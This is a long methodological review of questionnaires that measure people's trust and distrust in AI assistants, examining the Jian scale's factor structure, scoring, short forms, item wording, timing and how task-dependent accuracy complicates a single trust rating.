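*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reports two studies by McGrath, Lack and colleagues, each with 270 Americans. Each participant read a short description, or vignette, of an AI system and then rated the system on the 12 items. The exploratory analysis in Study 1 produced two factors, and item 4, which measures wariness, again loaded on both (0.40 and 0.48). In Study 2, McGrath and colleagues tried item 4 on each factor in turn. The model fitted better with item 4 on the distrust factor, but the RMSEA was still 0.09.

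| Study | Responses | Model | RMSEA | SRMR | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, second sample | 508 | Two factors | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Scharowski and colleagues | 2,970 | One factor | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.887 |
| Scharowski and colleagues | 2,970 | Two factors | 0.103 | 0.051 | 0.952 |
| McGrath and colleagues, Study 2 | 270 | Two factors, item 4 with distrust | 0.09 | Not reported | 0.96 |
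| McGrath and colleagues, Study 2 | 270 | Two factors, item 4 with trust | 0.11 | Not reported | 0.94 |

The trouble with item 4 is understandable, because most of the other items are judgements about the system, whereas wariness partly describes the respondent. A careful student may be wary of every AI tool, including one she considers excellent.

Internal consistency is less of a concern. In the video study, alpha was 0.94 for the trust items and 0.88 for the distrust items, and omega was 0.95 and 0.89. McGrath and colleagues report an alpha of 0.94 for all 12 items in both of their studies. These coefficients don't measure whether scores are stable over time. Participants in the video study filled in the scale twice, but each time about a different system. Cai and colleagues list test-retest reliability as a task for future research.

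### Do scores fall when the AI behaves badly?

Scores on the Jian scale clearly distinguish a good system from a terrible one. These are the averages from the video study:

| Video | Trust score | Distrust score |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, right answers | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot, wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Car, safe driving | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car, unsafe driving | 2.06 | 4.95 |

Whether the AI behaved well or badly accounted for 45% of the variance in trust scores and 41% in distrust scores, while whether it was a chatbot or a car accounted for 1% or less of the variance in each.

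A chatbot that made no errors received an average trust score only about half a point above the middle of the scale. Participants may reasonably have thought that they could tell little from easy questions about how a chatbot handles hard ones. They also rated the risk in that video at 8 out of 100, so the situation involved little of the vulnerability that trust requires.

McGrath and colleagues found similarly large effects with their vignettes. In Study 1 they varied the performance of a self-driving car, a medical diagnosis app and a virtual assistant that recommended phone plans. In the low-performance version, the assistant's top recommendation had left the user stuck for six months with poor reception and too little data. The average score on all 12 items was 3.38 in this version and 5.03 when the assistant had recommended a good plan. Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages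 divided by the standard deviation) was between 1.6 and 1.9 for the three systems, and psychologists often call 0.8 large.

Study 2 varied the system's integrity and replaced the medical app with a flight booking app. In the low-integrity version, the phone-plan assistant put sponsored plans first without telling the user. The effects were between 1.5 and 2.5, about as large as those of poor performance. So readers can't tell from a low score alone whether users think an assistant is inaccurate or working for someone else. The two manipulations partly overlapped, though, because the user misled by the sponsored results also ended up with a more expensive plan.

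Both research groups compared extreme cases. Questionnaire scores that differ between a chatbot with good arithmetic and one that gets the order of 50 and 5,000 wrong may not differ between assistants with 95% and 75% accuracy. The participants also watched or read about an AI without using one, and they learned from the materials how well it had performed, which users of a real assistant often have to find out for themselves.

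McGrath and colleagues also tested whether trust scores predict intentions, which participants reported by rating statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". The researchers first predicted these intentions from demographics, people's general tendency to trust humans and machines, and the version of the vignette they had read, then added the trust score. In Study 1, adding the score raised the explained variance from 35–64% to 73–88%, depending on the system. In Study 2, it rose from 32–54% to 70–80%.

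These figures are remarkably good for a psychological questionnaire, and probably too good. Participants rated "I can trust the system" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" in the same session, about the same imaginary situation and on the same kind of seven-point scale. Some of the agreement between their answers may only reflect how similar the questions are. Participants also didn't have to follow a recommendation or face consequences for a mistake, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people do not always act as they intend.

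A general tendency to trust mattered less than the system's behaviour. In Study 1, respondents' tendency to trust machines correlated only weakly with their scores for the three systems (0.13 to 0.28), and their tendency to trust other people had almost no correlation. Cai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 with trust in other people in their Chinese sample, but this accounts for only about 5% of the variance. These results are reassuring for measuring trust in a particular assistant, since scores should depend more on the assistant than on the respondent's personality.

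### A second attitude, or a second kind of wording?

All five distrust items are unfavourable to the system, and all seven trust items are favourable or neutral. The second factor could therefore reflect a separate attitude of distrust, or only the way people respond to negative wording. Scharowski and Perrig (2023) set out both positions in *Distrust in (X)AI* and concluded that the question was still open.

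People who see distrust as a separate attitude from trust draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who argued that both help people cope with uncertainty. In his account, someone who trusts stops considering what could go wrong and takes the risk, while someone who distrusts concentrates on what could go wrong and takes precautions. Luhmann also thought that distrust involves stronger emotions. Brain-imaging research fits this idea, since it links trust with areas involved in reward and prediction, and distrust with areas involved in intense emotion and fear of loss. There is also evidence that people can have positive and negative feelings about the same thing at the same time, as smokers who want to quit do about cigarettes.

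Another argument for treating trust and distrust as two attitudes is less convincing. Scharowski and Perrig point out that a person might trust ChatGPT to write an email but distrust it to write code or play chess. This is a good reason to ask about each task separately, but it isn't evidence of two attitudes, because a single scale from distrust to trust, filled in once per task, would capture the difference. A better example would be someone who both trusts and distrusts an assistant on the same task.

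However, the organisational researchers Schoorman, Mayer and Davis argued in 2007 that if trust and distrust are opposites, treating them as separate concepts adds little. They objected that researchers who claimed to study distrust had merely reversed questions about trust. A similar issue arose with the System Usability Scale, a popular questionnaire on how easy software is to use. Its positive and negative items also formed two factors, but Lewis and Sauro recommended treating it as a measure of one thing because there was no theoretical reason to separate the factors.

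A few careless respondents are enough to produce a second factor in a scale that measures only one attitude. Suppose that trust and distrust are exact opposites, and that 90 out of 100 people answer that way. Half of them mark 2 on every trust item and 6 on every distrust item, and the other half do the reverse. The remaining ten people stop reading and mark 6 on every item. The correlation between trust items and distrust items is then −0.82 instead of −1, while the items within each group still correlate perfectly, so a factor analysis would find two factors. Scharowski and Perrig cite research from 1985 in which having 10% careless respondents was also enough to distort the results.

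In the video study, the correlation between trust and distrust scores was −0.70. Dividing by √(0.94 × 0.88) to correct for imperfect scale reliability gives about −0.77, close to the result of the careless-answer example. But carelessness is probably not the main explanation, since the survey included attention checks and the researchers excluded only 15 of the 1,500 people they recruited. Careful respondents can have the same effect if they have no strong opinion and reasonably agree a little with both "reliable" and "deceptive", or if they don't see the two words as opposites.

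Scharowski and colleagues see participants' emotions as further support for treating trust and distrust as separate attitudes. Positive emotions correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, and negative emotions correlated at −0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust. If distrust were the reverse of trust, each kind of emotion should correlate about equally strongly with both, with opposite signs.

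A simpler explanation is that some people tend to mark high numbers whatever the question. Suppose the true correlations with positive emotions are 0.29 for trust and −0.29 for distrust, as one would expect if the two were opposites. If this habit adds 0.12 to both, the results are 0.41 and −0.17, exactly as observed. The habit could also explain the correlations with negative emotions, if the true values are −0.39 for trust and 0.39 for distrust and it adds 0.07 to both. The correlations with emotions therefore can't settle the dispute, although this doesn't prove that the habit affected them.

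Another possibility is that the second factor concerns a particular kind of threat. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes a 22-item questionnaire that includes two of Jian's distrust items, "deceptive" and "underhanded". These are grouped with "It is risky to interact with AI", apart from the items on competence. People may answer them by considering whether the AI could harm them rather than whether it is usually right. But all three items are negative, so their wording could also explain the grouping.

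To separate the explanations, researchers would need statements in which wording and attitude point in different directions. Because the two-dimensional view separates a lack of confidence from active suspicion, the two explanations lead to different predictions for statements like these:

| New statement | Groups with, if distrust is a separate attitude | Groups with, if wording is the cause |
|---|---|---|
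| I have little confidence in the assistant | Trust items | Distrust items |
| I feel free of suspicion about the assistant | Distrust items | Trust items |

The Jian scale has no statements of this kind, so further factor analyses of the original 12 items are unlikely to resolve the question, however large the sample.

Even a clear result would not show whether the distinction between trust and distrust matters. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) calls for research on whether the two have different causes and consequences. Scharowski and colleagues suggest testing whether high distrust predicts reliance better than low trust does. Participants could answer both trust and distrust items, then work with an assistant whose errors the researchers know. If people with the same trust score check more answers when their distrust score is higher, the distrust score is useful. The researchers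 could also try to change one attitude without the other, for example by telling participants that the assistant's maker takes money for recommendations but that its answers are as accurate as before. If distrust rises while trust barely changes, it would be hard to argue that the two are opposites.

### One score or two?

The two research groups found similar structures but give opposite advice. Scharowski and colleagues "strongly advise against" combining all the items into one score. They recommend averaging the trust and distrust items separately, without reversing the distrust items. McGrath and colleagues reverse the distrust items and average all 12. They also offer a short form of three trust items. Cai and colleagues also average all 12 items, although they found two factors.

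McGrath and colleagues defend their choice by citing the whole scale's high internal consistency, which they take as a sign that the items measure a similar concept. But an alpha of 0.94 can't support that conclusion, since two clearly separate factors can produce a value almost as high. They also mention that trust and distrust might both be parts of a broader attitude. This is possible, but it can't be tested with only two factors, because the single correlation between them fits a shared broader attitude just as well as two related attitudes.

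The choice of scoring changes the results. Carla, the invented user who was wary of an assistant she found dependable, had a trust score of 6 and a distrust score of 5, while Finn had scores of 3 and 2. With the distrust items reversed, their 12-item averages are 4.75 and 4.25, so two very different users look nearly the same. This is a serious problem for studying reliance, because Carla is more likely than Finn to use the assistant and check its answers.

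The scoring also affects comparisons between studies. The chatbot with the right answers had an average trust score of 4.57, but a 12-item average of the same data would be about 5.04. A reader who compared the 4.57 with the 5.03 for McGrath's successful phone-plan assistant might think that people trusted the phone-plan assistant more, but the difference is entirely due to the scoring.

Reporting trust and distrust separately is the better choice for most studies, even when the researchers doubt that distrust is a separate attitude. Readers can calculate the 12-item average from the two scores, as (7 × trust + 5 × (8 − distrust)) / 12, but they cannot recover the two scores from the average.

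## Choosing, wording and giving the questionnaire

The Jian scale has many alternatives. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found 30 scales, as well as many single questions that researchers had made up for their own studies. They warn that different scales capture different parts of trust. If researchers change an assistant's accuracy but use a questionnaire mostly about the intentions of the assistant's maker, they may wrongly conclude that accuracy has no effect on trust. For a study of AI accuracy, it therefore matters how many of a scale's items concern performance, as well as how thoroughly researchers have tested the scale.

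### Alternatives from automation research

In 2000, Madsen and Gregor published a 25-item questionnaire on trust in computers, starting from factors that experienced computer users had proposed. Chancey and colleagues adapted it to Lee and See's account in 2017. They used the items on perceived reliability to measure trust based on performance, those on understandability to measure trust based on process, and those on faith to measure trust based on purpose. The performance score is attractive for studying accuracy because it leaves out process and purpose.

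Chancey and colleagues tested their version with an alarm system. All three parts had high internal consistency (alphas of 0.91 to 0.96). False alarms lowered trust, which partly explained why people responded to fewer alarms. This is more evidence about accuracy and behaviour than Jian and colleagues had for their scale, but an alarm has only one function, and users soon learn whether it was right.

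Körber's 2019 questionnaire covers more topics. The HRI Scale Database's entry *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists 19 items on the system's competence and predictability, the respondent's familiarity with similar systems, the developers, and automation in general. Separate items on the developers ("The developers take my well-being seriously") are useful for AI assistants, since a person may think well of a product and badly of the company behind it. However, the database's raters found no second test of the factor structure, and two of the items were added after the analysis. One item, "The system might make sporadic errors", is true of every AI assistant, so if researchers count agreement with it as low trust, well-informed respondents will get lower trust scores.

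The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) has nine items, four on whether respondents understand the system and five on how well it performs. Operators had disliked items in other questionnaires that attributed intentions to simple machines, and TOAST's developers wanted to avoid such items. Wojton, Porter and colleagues found the two expected factors in both a military-affiliated sample and a civilian one.

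Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, gave TOAST to 294 people who sorted bullets from empty casings with an automated helper. The helper was right 90% of the time for half of them and 60% for the rest. After the first round, scores had fallen in the 60% group and barely changed in the 90% group, as they should. But final scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the study's measure of reliance, which was based on how participants' choices changed with the penalty for errors.

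TOAST's understanding and performance items need separate scores, because a single average would be misleading for an AI assistant. When Ishaan, the Edinburgh student, found that ChatGPT had invented references, he presumably understood its limitations better and thought less of its performance. If each of his four understanding answers rose by one point and each of his five performance answers fell by one, his average would drop by only 0.11.

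In 2023, Hoffman and colleagues published an eight-item scale for explainable AI (systems that give reasons for their outputs). Most of its items are about performance, such as feeling safe that the system's answers will be right. The scale did well in the video study with 1,485 participants, where the Jian scale had problems. But some items don't suit chatbots well. One is about speed, and another combines "The system is very reliable" with being able to count on it "to be correct all the time". A sensible user of an assistant that is right 95% of the time might agree with the first half and reject the second.

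### Do the Jian and Chancey scales measure the same thing?

Researchers compared the two scales using answers from 129 students in four flight-simulator experiments. The students steered with a joystick while an imperfect alarm system helped them monitor engine gauges. Because the students answered the scales repeatedly, the researchers used a multilevel factor analysis, which separates differences between people from changes within the same person.

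Each scale had its expected structure, with three factors for Chancey's and two for Jian's, but the scales were only weakly related. Jian's trust factor predicted all three of Chancey's factors, with small to medium effects, while its distrust factor predicted none.

In some of these experiments, the choice of scale changed the result, which a team using only one scale would not have noticed. When students had three tasks to do at once instead of two, they reported more trust on the Jian scale but about the same on the Chancey scale. In another experiment, a heavier workload lowered trust on the Chancey scale but not on the Jian scale.

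The two scales overlap but don't measure the same thing. The researchers conclude that a study based on Lee and See's theory should not use the Jian scale to measure trust. They object mainly to its distrust items, and scoring those separately would address much of the objection. The comparison can't show which scale tracks accuracy more closely, because all four experiments used the same alarm system.

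### Scales for generative AI

Since 2025, several groups have written new scales on the grounds that people converse with generative AI and may come to see it as a partner. The largest is probably the 22-item Human-AI Trust Scale in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*. Its developers drew on older scales and interviews, then surveyed people in China and the United States, with 1,546 respondents for the exploratory factor analysis and 1,426 for the confirmatory one. They found four factors: affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. The competence score is the relevant one for a study of accuracy, and averaging it with a score for emotional attachment would obscure it.

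De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, developed a shorter, six-item scale. They surveyed 1,000 Americans and analysed the structure of the answers from the 521 who had used a large language model (LLM), the technology behind ChatGPT. A two-factor model fitted these answers very well in the confirmatory analysis (CFI 0.995, RMSEA 0.046). They call the factors "closeness" and "reliance", although the "reliance" items record opinions, not behaviour.

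One of those items is "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine". De Duro and colleagues suspect that people responded to the opening words and ignored the rest. They kept the item, which had the strongest link to the "reliance" factor (0.76) in their first analysis. As a result, someone who agrees because they always check and overrule the model gets a higher "reliance" score. Good fit indices can't reveal this problem, because a misread item can still correlate well with the others.

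A language model wrote the candidate items for *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*. Software then represented each item's meaning as numbers and grouped similar items, before any people tested them. This is much quicker than Jian and colleagues' word comparisons but, like them, it measures similarity of meaning, not people's attitudes.

Other new scales are narrower. *Construction and validation of the Emotional Trust in Artificial Intelligence Scale (CEIA)* covers feelings such as being emotionally validated by an AI, which have little to do with whether its answers are correct. *The impact of AI service quality on researchers’ work wellbeing* used a revised nine-item scale of epistemic trust in generative AI, meant for higher education. The scale's CFI (0.96) and SRMR (0.05) met the usual cutoffs for model fit, but its RMSEA (0.08) did not.

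The Jian scale is still a reasonable choice for researchers who want to compare their results with earlier ones. When comparison matters less, Hoffman's scale or the performance part of Chancey's seems to address accuracy more directly. None of these scales measures skill. Verí (2026) points out that trust scores describe a judgement about the system in *Beyond AI Literacy*, a review of measures for competent use of generative AI. An employer can't conclude from high trust scores that employees use an assistant well.

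### Twelve items or three

A participant who fills in the Jian scale after each of ten tasks gives 120 answers. McGrath and colleagues developed a short form, the S-TIAS, which reduces this to 30 by keeping only items 6, 10 and 11. These cover whether people are confident in the assistant, find it reliable and can trust it.

To choose the items, McGrath and colleagues reanalysed the answers from their first two studies, separately for each AI system. They preferred items that correlated strongly with the rest of the scale and with people's intention to use the system. They also preferred items whose removal lowered alpha and the average correlation between the remaining items. "I am familiar with the system" did worst. It correlated at 0.33 to 0.39 with the rest of the scale, compared with 0.83 to 0.93 for "I am confident in the system".

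This procedure puts distrust items at a disadvantage. Suppose that, after the distrust items are reverse-scored, any two items of the same kind correlate at 0.7 and any trust item correlates with any distrust item at 0.4. All 12 items are then equally good measures of their own factor. But a trust item correlates at 0.74 with the sum of the other 11, and a distrust item at only 0.66, because there are seven trust items and five distrust items. Their absence from the short form is therefore weak evidence that distrust items are unimportant.

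McGrath and colleagues tested the short form in two further studies, with 182 and 180 Americans. Participants read about either the good or the bad version of the phone-plan assistant, then filled in either the full scale or the short form. Study 3 varied the assistant's performance and Study 4 its integrity. The last column below shows the share of variance in intentions explained by the combination of trust scores, demographics, general tendencies to trust and which version participants read.

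| Study and form | Bad version | Good version | Cohen's *d* | Variance in intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 3, 12 items | 3.45 | 5.05 | 1.6 | 80% |
| Study 3, 3 items | 2.66 | 5.22 | 2.1 | 85% |
| Study 4, 12 items | 3.19 | 4.79 | 1.8 | 76% |
| Study 4, 3 items | 2.92 | 5.30 | 1.9 | 88% |

The short form distinguished the good assistant from the bad one at least as well as the full scale did. It also predicted intentions, but that result is less impressive because McGrath and colleagues had picked the items partly to predict intentions and tested them on the same kind of story. No participant filled in both forms, so the studies don't show how closely the two scores agree for the same person.

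The short form had an alpha of 0.97 in both studies. With three items, that implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between them, so the second and third items add little to the first. Factor analysis cannot test whether the three items measure a single factor. A one-factor model has six values to estimate from the items' six variances and covariances, so it normally fits perfectly whatever the items measure.

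The short form mainly loses information about why a score is low. Its scores were similar for bad advice (2.66) and hidden sponsorship (2.92), and it has no distrust items to help tell the two apart. A good compromise is to give the three short-form items after each task and all 12 items at the end of the session. Researchers who expect suspicion to change during the session could add a distrust item to the short form, but they would need to test the modified form and score that item separately.

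### Wording and order

Researchers usually reword the statements to fit the system they are studying. Scharowski and colleagues changed "the system" to "the AI", McGrath and colleagues wrote "the AI assistant", and *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) used "the automated decision aid". *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which reviews such changes to the Jian scale, warns that changing parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undermine its validity.

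Replacing the noun that names the system can change what people rate. "The AI" might make respondents think of AI in general. "ChatGPT" may remind them of news about the company or of a different version they use at home. The safest wording is probably "the assistant", with an instruction that this means the one the respondent has just used. The original instruction to describe one's impression "while operating a machine" has to be removed.

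Some statements are harder to adapt. "The system provides security" could refer to data protection, physical safety or a feeling of reassurance. "I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs" is awkward for a user who suspects the outputs but thinks a chatbot has no intent. One respondent may refuse to attribute "integrity" to software, while another may take it to mean that the assistant doesn't promote sponsors.

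*Mortal vs. Machine*, which presents a scale for comparing trust in humans and robots, leaves out benevolence for this kind of reason, arguing that current robots cannot show real goodwill and that existing items on benevolence make many people drop out. In McGrath's data, "integrity" and "security" correlated fairly well with the other items (0.54 to 0.82), so people seem to answer them in line with their general opinion, but that doesn't show what they understood by the words. It would be worth asking ten or so people to explain their answers aloud before the main study. If some can't make sense of a statement, a "does not apply" box is better than a forced answer, and the researchers can report how many people ticked it.

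*Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the original form of the Jian scale biases answers, and found a skew towards positive ratings. It also found at least 100 reports in which researchers had used the scale unaltered, so the skew may affect many studies.

How much this matters depends on the claim. Suppose the form adds half a point to everyone's trust score. A comparison between two assistants is still sound, because both scores are half a point too high. But a researcher who concludes from an average of 4.3 that users lean towards trust is mistaken, because the average would be 3.8 without the skew, below the middle of the scale. Comparisons also become less accurate near the top of the scale, because people who would have scored 6.5 and 7 both score 7.

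The unequal number of trust and distrust items may be one source of positive bias. A respondent who marks 6 on all 12 items gets an average of 4.33 after the distrust items are reversed, which looks like mild trust. With equal numbers of each, the average would be 4. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* gives an example of this balancing.

In that 2026 paper, the researchers reworded three of Hoffman's items so that four statements were favourable and four unfavourable. But rewording an item can change what it measures. For example, they turned "efficient in that it works very quickly" into "inefficient in that it works very slowly", and someone who finds the system neither fast nor slow would reject both.

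Item order is easier to deal with. The Jian scale begins with all five distrust items, so respondents read about deception and harm before rating anything favourable. If this affects their later answers, a larger sample won't remove the effect, because everyone sees the same order. Randomising the order for each respondent spreads the effect across the items. Researchers who need to compare their results with older studies could give half of the participants the original order, which would also show how much the order changes the answers.

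### When to ask

Before people have used an assistant, their answers mostly reflect its reputation and their general tendency to trust machines. Kohn and colleagues note that this tendency matters less as people gain experience. The same score before and after use can therefore have different causes. The early score is still useful as a baseline.

Researchers typically give the 12 items only at the end of a task or block, because answering them interrupts people and may influence how they use the AI. However, an error's effect on trust fades, so recent errors affect the scores more than earlier ones. If the effect shrinks by 30% with each further task, an error in the first of ten tasks has 4% of its original effect left at the end, compared with 100% for an error in the last task. Two participants who saw the same errors in a different order could then give quite different scores, so the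 order of tasks should vary between participants.

Porter and Fealing gave TOAST three times, and their results depended on the timing. In the group with the 90% accurate helper, trust was about the same after the first round as before it. It fell significantly after the second round, although the helper's accuracy hadn't changed. In that round, participants had to decide whether to use the helper for four objects at a time, and the penalties for errors varied. Porter and Fealing suggest that people may have lost trust because they couldn't change their minds after each object. Boredom with the task or the repeated questionnaire could also be responsible, since everyone answered it all three times.

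More frequent ratings can show what changes trust from moment to moment. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 75 participants did 40 trials of a memory test. In each trial they first answered alone, then saw the aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and marked their trust on a line. The study found two biases in how they adjusted their trust. One was a contrast effect, and the other was an outcome bias, in which the result of a trial affects how people judge the aid. A questionnaire at the end would have reduced those 40 adjustments to one number.

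However, interim questions may change the behaviour that researchers want to observe. A student who has to rate the assistant's reliability after every answer may start to check answers she would otherwise have accepted, and so seem better calibrated than she is in everyday use. Or she may follow the next suggestion because she has just said that she trusts the assistant. Researchers can estimate the effect by leaving out the interim questions for a random half of the participants and comparing how often each half accepts wrong answers. Within each task, the rating should come after the participant has decided whether to use the output.

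### One set of answers, three conclusions

Suppose that Gita, an invented user, has worked with an assistant for a year and gives these answers on the Jian scale:

| Item | Answer | Item | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Deceptive | 5 | 7. Provides security | 3 |
| 2. Underhanded | 3 | 8. Has integrity | 3 |
| 3. Suspicious | 6 | 9. Dependable | 5 |
| 4. Wary | 6 | 10. Reliable | 6 |
| 5. Harmful outcome | 4 | 11. Can trust | 5 |
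| 6. Confident | 6 | 12. Familiar | 7 |

Her distrust answers add up to 24 and her trust answers to 35. Reversing the five distrust answers changes their total to 40 − 24 = 16.

| Scoring | Calculation | Result | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate scores | 35 / 7 and 24 / 5 | Trust 5.0, distrust 4.8 | She trusts the assistant and is suspicious of it |
| One reversed average | (35 + 16) / 12 | 4.25 | She is close to neutral |
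| Short form | (6 + 6 + 5) / 3 | 5.67 | She trusts it a great deal |

The calculations are all correct, but they suggest different ways she might use the assistant. The short form suggests that she would accept most of its answers. The separate scores make it more plausible that she uses it often and checks its output.

The scoring method also determines which changes in trust are visible. If Gita reads that the assistant's maker has been hiding sponsored results, and each of her distrust answers rises by one point, her distrust score rises from 4.8 to 5.8. Her 12-item average falls from 4.25 to 3.83, from slightly trusting to slightly distrustful, but her short-form score stays at 5.67. Researchers should therefore commit to a scoring method before they see the data, and publish the answers to each item so that others can calculate the other scores.

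## Does the scale still work when accuracy differs by task?

Each AI system in the validation studies performed either well or badly, but a real assistant can do well on some tasks and badly on others. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so an assistant may be almost faultless with easy text and noticeably worse with easy pictures.

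Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model was right on every repeated attempt and every closely related version of a question. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, this ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, as Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. Everyday accuracy on easy questions is probably higher than these figures, because the researchers built the test from prompts that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong.

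Accuracy is much lower on specialist knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and business. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the online leaderboard, at 67% (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*). The other 33% includes questions the model declined to answer as well as wrong answers. When the benchmark came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that no model led in every domain. Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health.

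Press reports from September 2026 give even lower accuracy figures. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that major models failed to answer 57% of financial questions correctly. *Study: AI Shopping Assistants Are Wrong 86% of the Time* (Cawley, 2026) covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. These percentages depend on how strictly the answers were marked (an outdated price might count as an error), so we can't conclude from them that assistants are worse at shopping than at finance.

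Accuracy can also vary within a single subject. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated policies as current, and several gave a single rule for the whole UK where England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different ones. A user who has had several good answers about benefits may have no warning that the correct answer to her next question depends on where she lives.

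### What the validation studies showed people

In the videos that Scharowski and colleagues showed participants, the chatbot was either right about everything or wrong about everything. When wrong, it even said that "the sky has the color brown". In the vignettes of *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, each participant read about one system that had served its user well or badly on one occasion. Neither study shows how people score a system that is good at one task and bad at another.

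*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* came closer to real use, because its 385 participants saw advice written by a language model, GPT o3. Each participant read one of 27 medical cases, chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and waiting, then read the model's advice and chose again. But all the cases involved the same kind of task, and each participant saw only one case, so nobody could learn where the model was more or less accurate.

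### What "the assistant" refers to

A respondent who rates "the system" has to decide what that means. For an assistant, it could mean the last answer, the tasks she uses it for most, everything it can do, or AI in general.

Newer questionnaires don't necessarily solve this problem. The items in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* refer to "generative AI tools", so a respondent may have several products in mind. One item describes the tools' performance as "stable and consistent". Someone who has learned that her assistant is good at summaries but poor at references should disagree, which lowers her trust score even though her belief is accurate.

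*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* criticises the Jian scale for its context-independent wording, and questions whether people can meaningfully say that a system is "underhanded" after it gives them health advice. TAIGHA's trust items, which are about the advice, correlated at 0.67 with the Jian scale. The two measures therefore shared about 45% of their variance, even though participants completed both after reading the same advice. Measurement error and differences in content could explain much of the remaining variance.

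Even respondents who agree on what the assistant is may combine their experiences differently. Imagine a user who would give a trust rating of 6 for summaries and 2 for references, and who uses the assistant for summaries four times out of five. If she has to give a single rating, it could be any of these:

| How she arrives at one rating | Rating |
|---|---|
| She thinks of the task she does most | 6.0 |
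| She weights each task by how often she does it | 5.2 |
| She gives both tasks equal weight | 4.0 |
| She judges the assistant by its weakest task | 2.0 |

Her attitude is the same in every row. If she fills in the questionnaire again next month and thinks of references first, her score could fall by several points even though neither her trust nor the assistant has changed. Nobody knows which of these methods people typically use. The Edinburgh students' overall trust in ChatGPT was most closely, though still weakly, related to their trust in it for sourcing references, its lowest-rated task. This fits the last row better than the first.

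*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* has a general score, the average of 11 items about "AI assistants like ChatGPT or similar tools", but it also asks about five kinds of health task separately. For each, participants rate a language model and a traditional search engine, and the researchers subtract the search rating from the AI rating. This should remove some of the caution that comes from the task itself. For example, someone who is nervous about any online information on drug doses will give both low ratings, so the difference will be small. But the difference also depends on how good people think search is for that task.

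### A correct average with a 32-point error

A single rating can hide serious miscalibration even if everyone understands the question in the same way. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time on four fifths of a user's tasks and 55% of the time on the rest, for an average accuracy of 87% (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 55). A user who expects 87% on every task is right about the average but underestimates the assistant by 8 percentage points on most tasks and overestimates it by 32 on the rest.

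| | Strong tasks (80% of use) | Weak task (20% of use) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95 | 55 | 87 |
| User's expectation | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| Difference | −8 | +32 | 0 |

The accuracy she expects from the assistant is exactly right on average but 32 points too high on its weak task. Of 100 answers, 13 are wrong: four of the 80 on strong tasks and nine of the 20 on the weak task. If she has time to check 20 answers and picks them at random, she will check between two and three of the wrong ones on average. If she checks all the answers on the weak task instead, she will check nine. Her expectations give her no reason to choose the weak task, so being right on average is of little use to her.

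The average also depends on how each person uses the assistant. A colleague who uses it for its weak task four times out of five gets an accuracy of 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 55, or 63%. If both users judged the assistant correctly from their own experience, the first would expect 87% accuracy and the colleague 63%. A researcher who saw only their overall ratings might conclude that the first user trusts the assistant too much or the colleague too little.

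A large change in accuracy on one task may also barely change the average. If an update lowered accuracy on the weak task from 55% to 35%, the first user's average would fall by only four points, to 83%. A trust score that followed average accuracy perfectly would hardly change, although 13 of her 20 answers on that task would now be wrong instead of nine.

### When ratings of two tasks are comparable

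Rating each task separately avoids the averaging. But a 5 for summaries has to mean the same as a 5 for references, which is the property of measurement invariance. Researchers test it with the factor model, in which each answer has three parts:

answer = intercept + loading × trust + error

The loading is how much the answer rises when trust rises by one point. The intercept is the part of the answer that doesn't depend on trust, and the error is everything else that affects the answer. Researchers fit the model to ratings from several tasks at once, requiring more and more of its parts to be equal across tasks.

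| Step | What has to be the same for every task | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural invariance | Which items belong to which factor | Only whether people group the items in the same way |
| Metric invariance | The loadings as well | How strongly trust is related to something else, such as checking |
| Scalar invariance | The intercepts as well | Average levels of trust |
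| Strict invariance | The error variances as well | How widely the raw scores spread |

Unequal loadings distort differences between people. For summaries, the answer to "The assistant is reliable" might equal the user's trust, so people with trust of 2 and 6 would answer 2 and 6. For brainstorming, where few people think in terms of reliability, the answer might be 2 + 0.5 × trust. People with the same levels of trust would then answer 3 and 5, which halves the gap between them.

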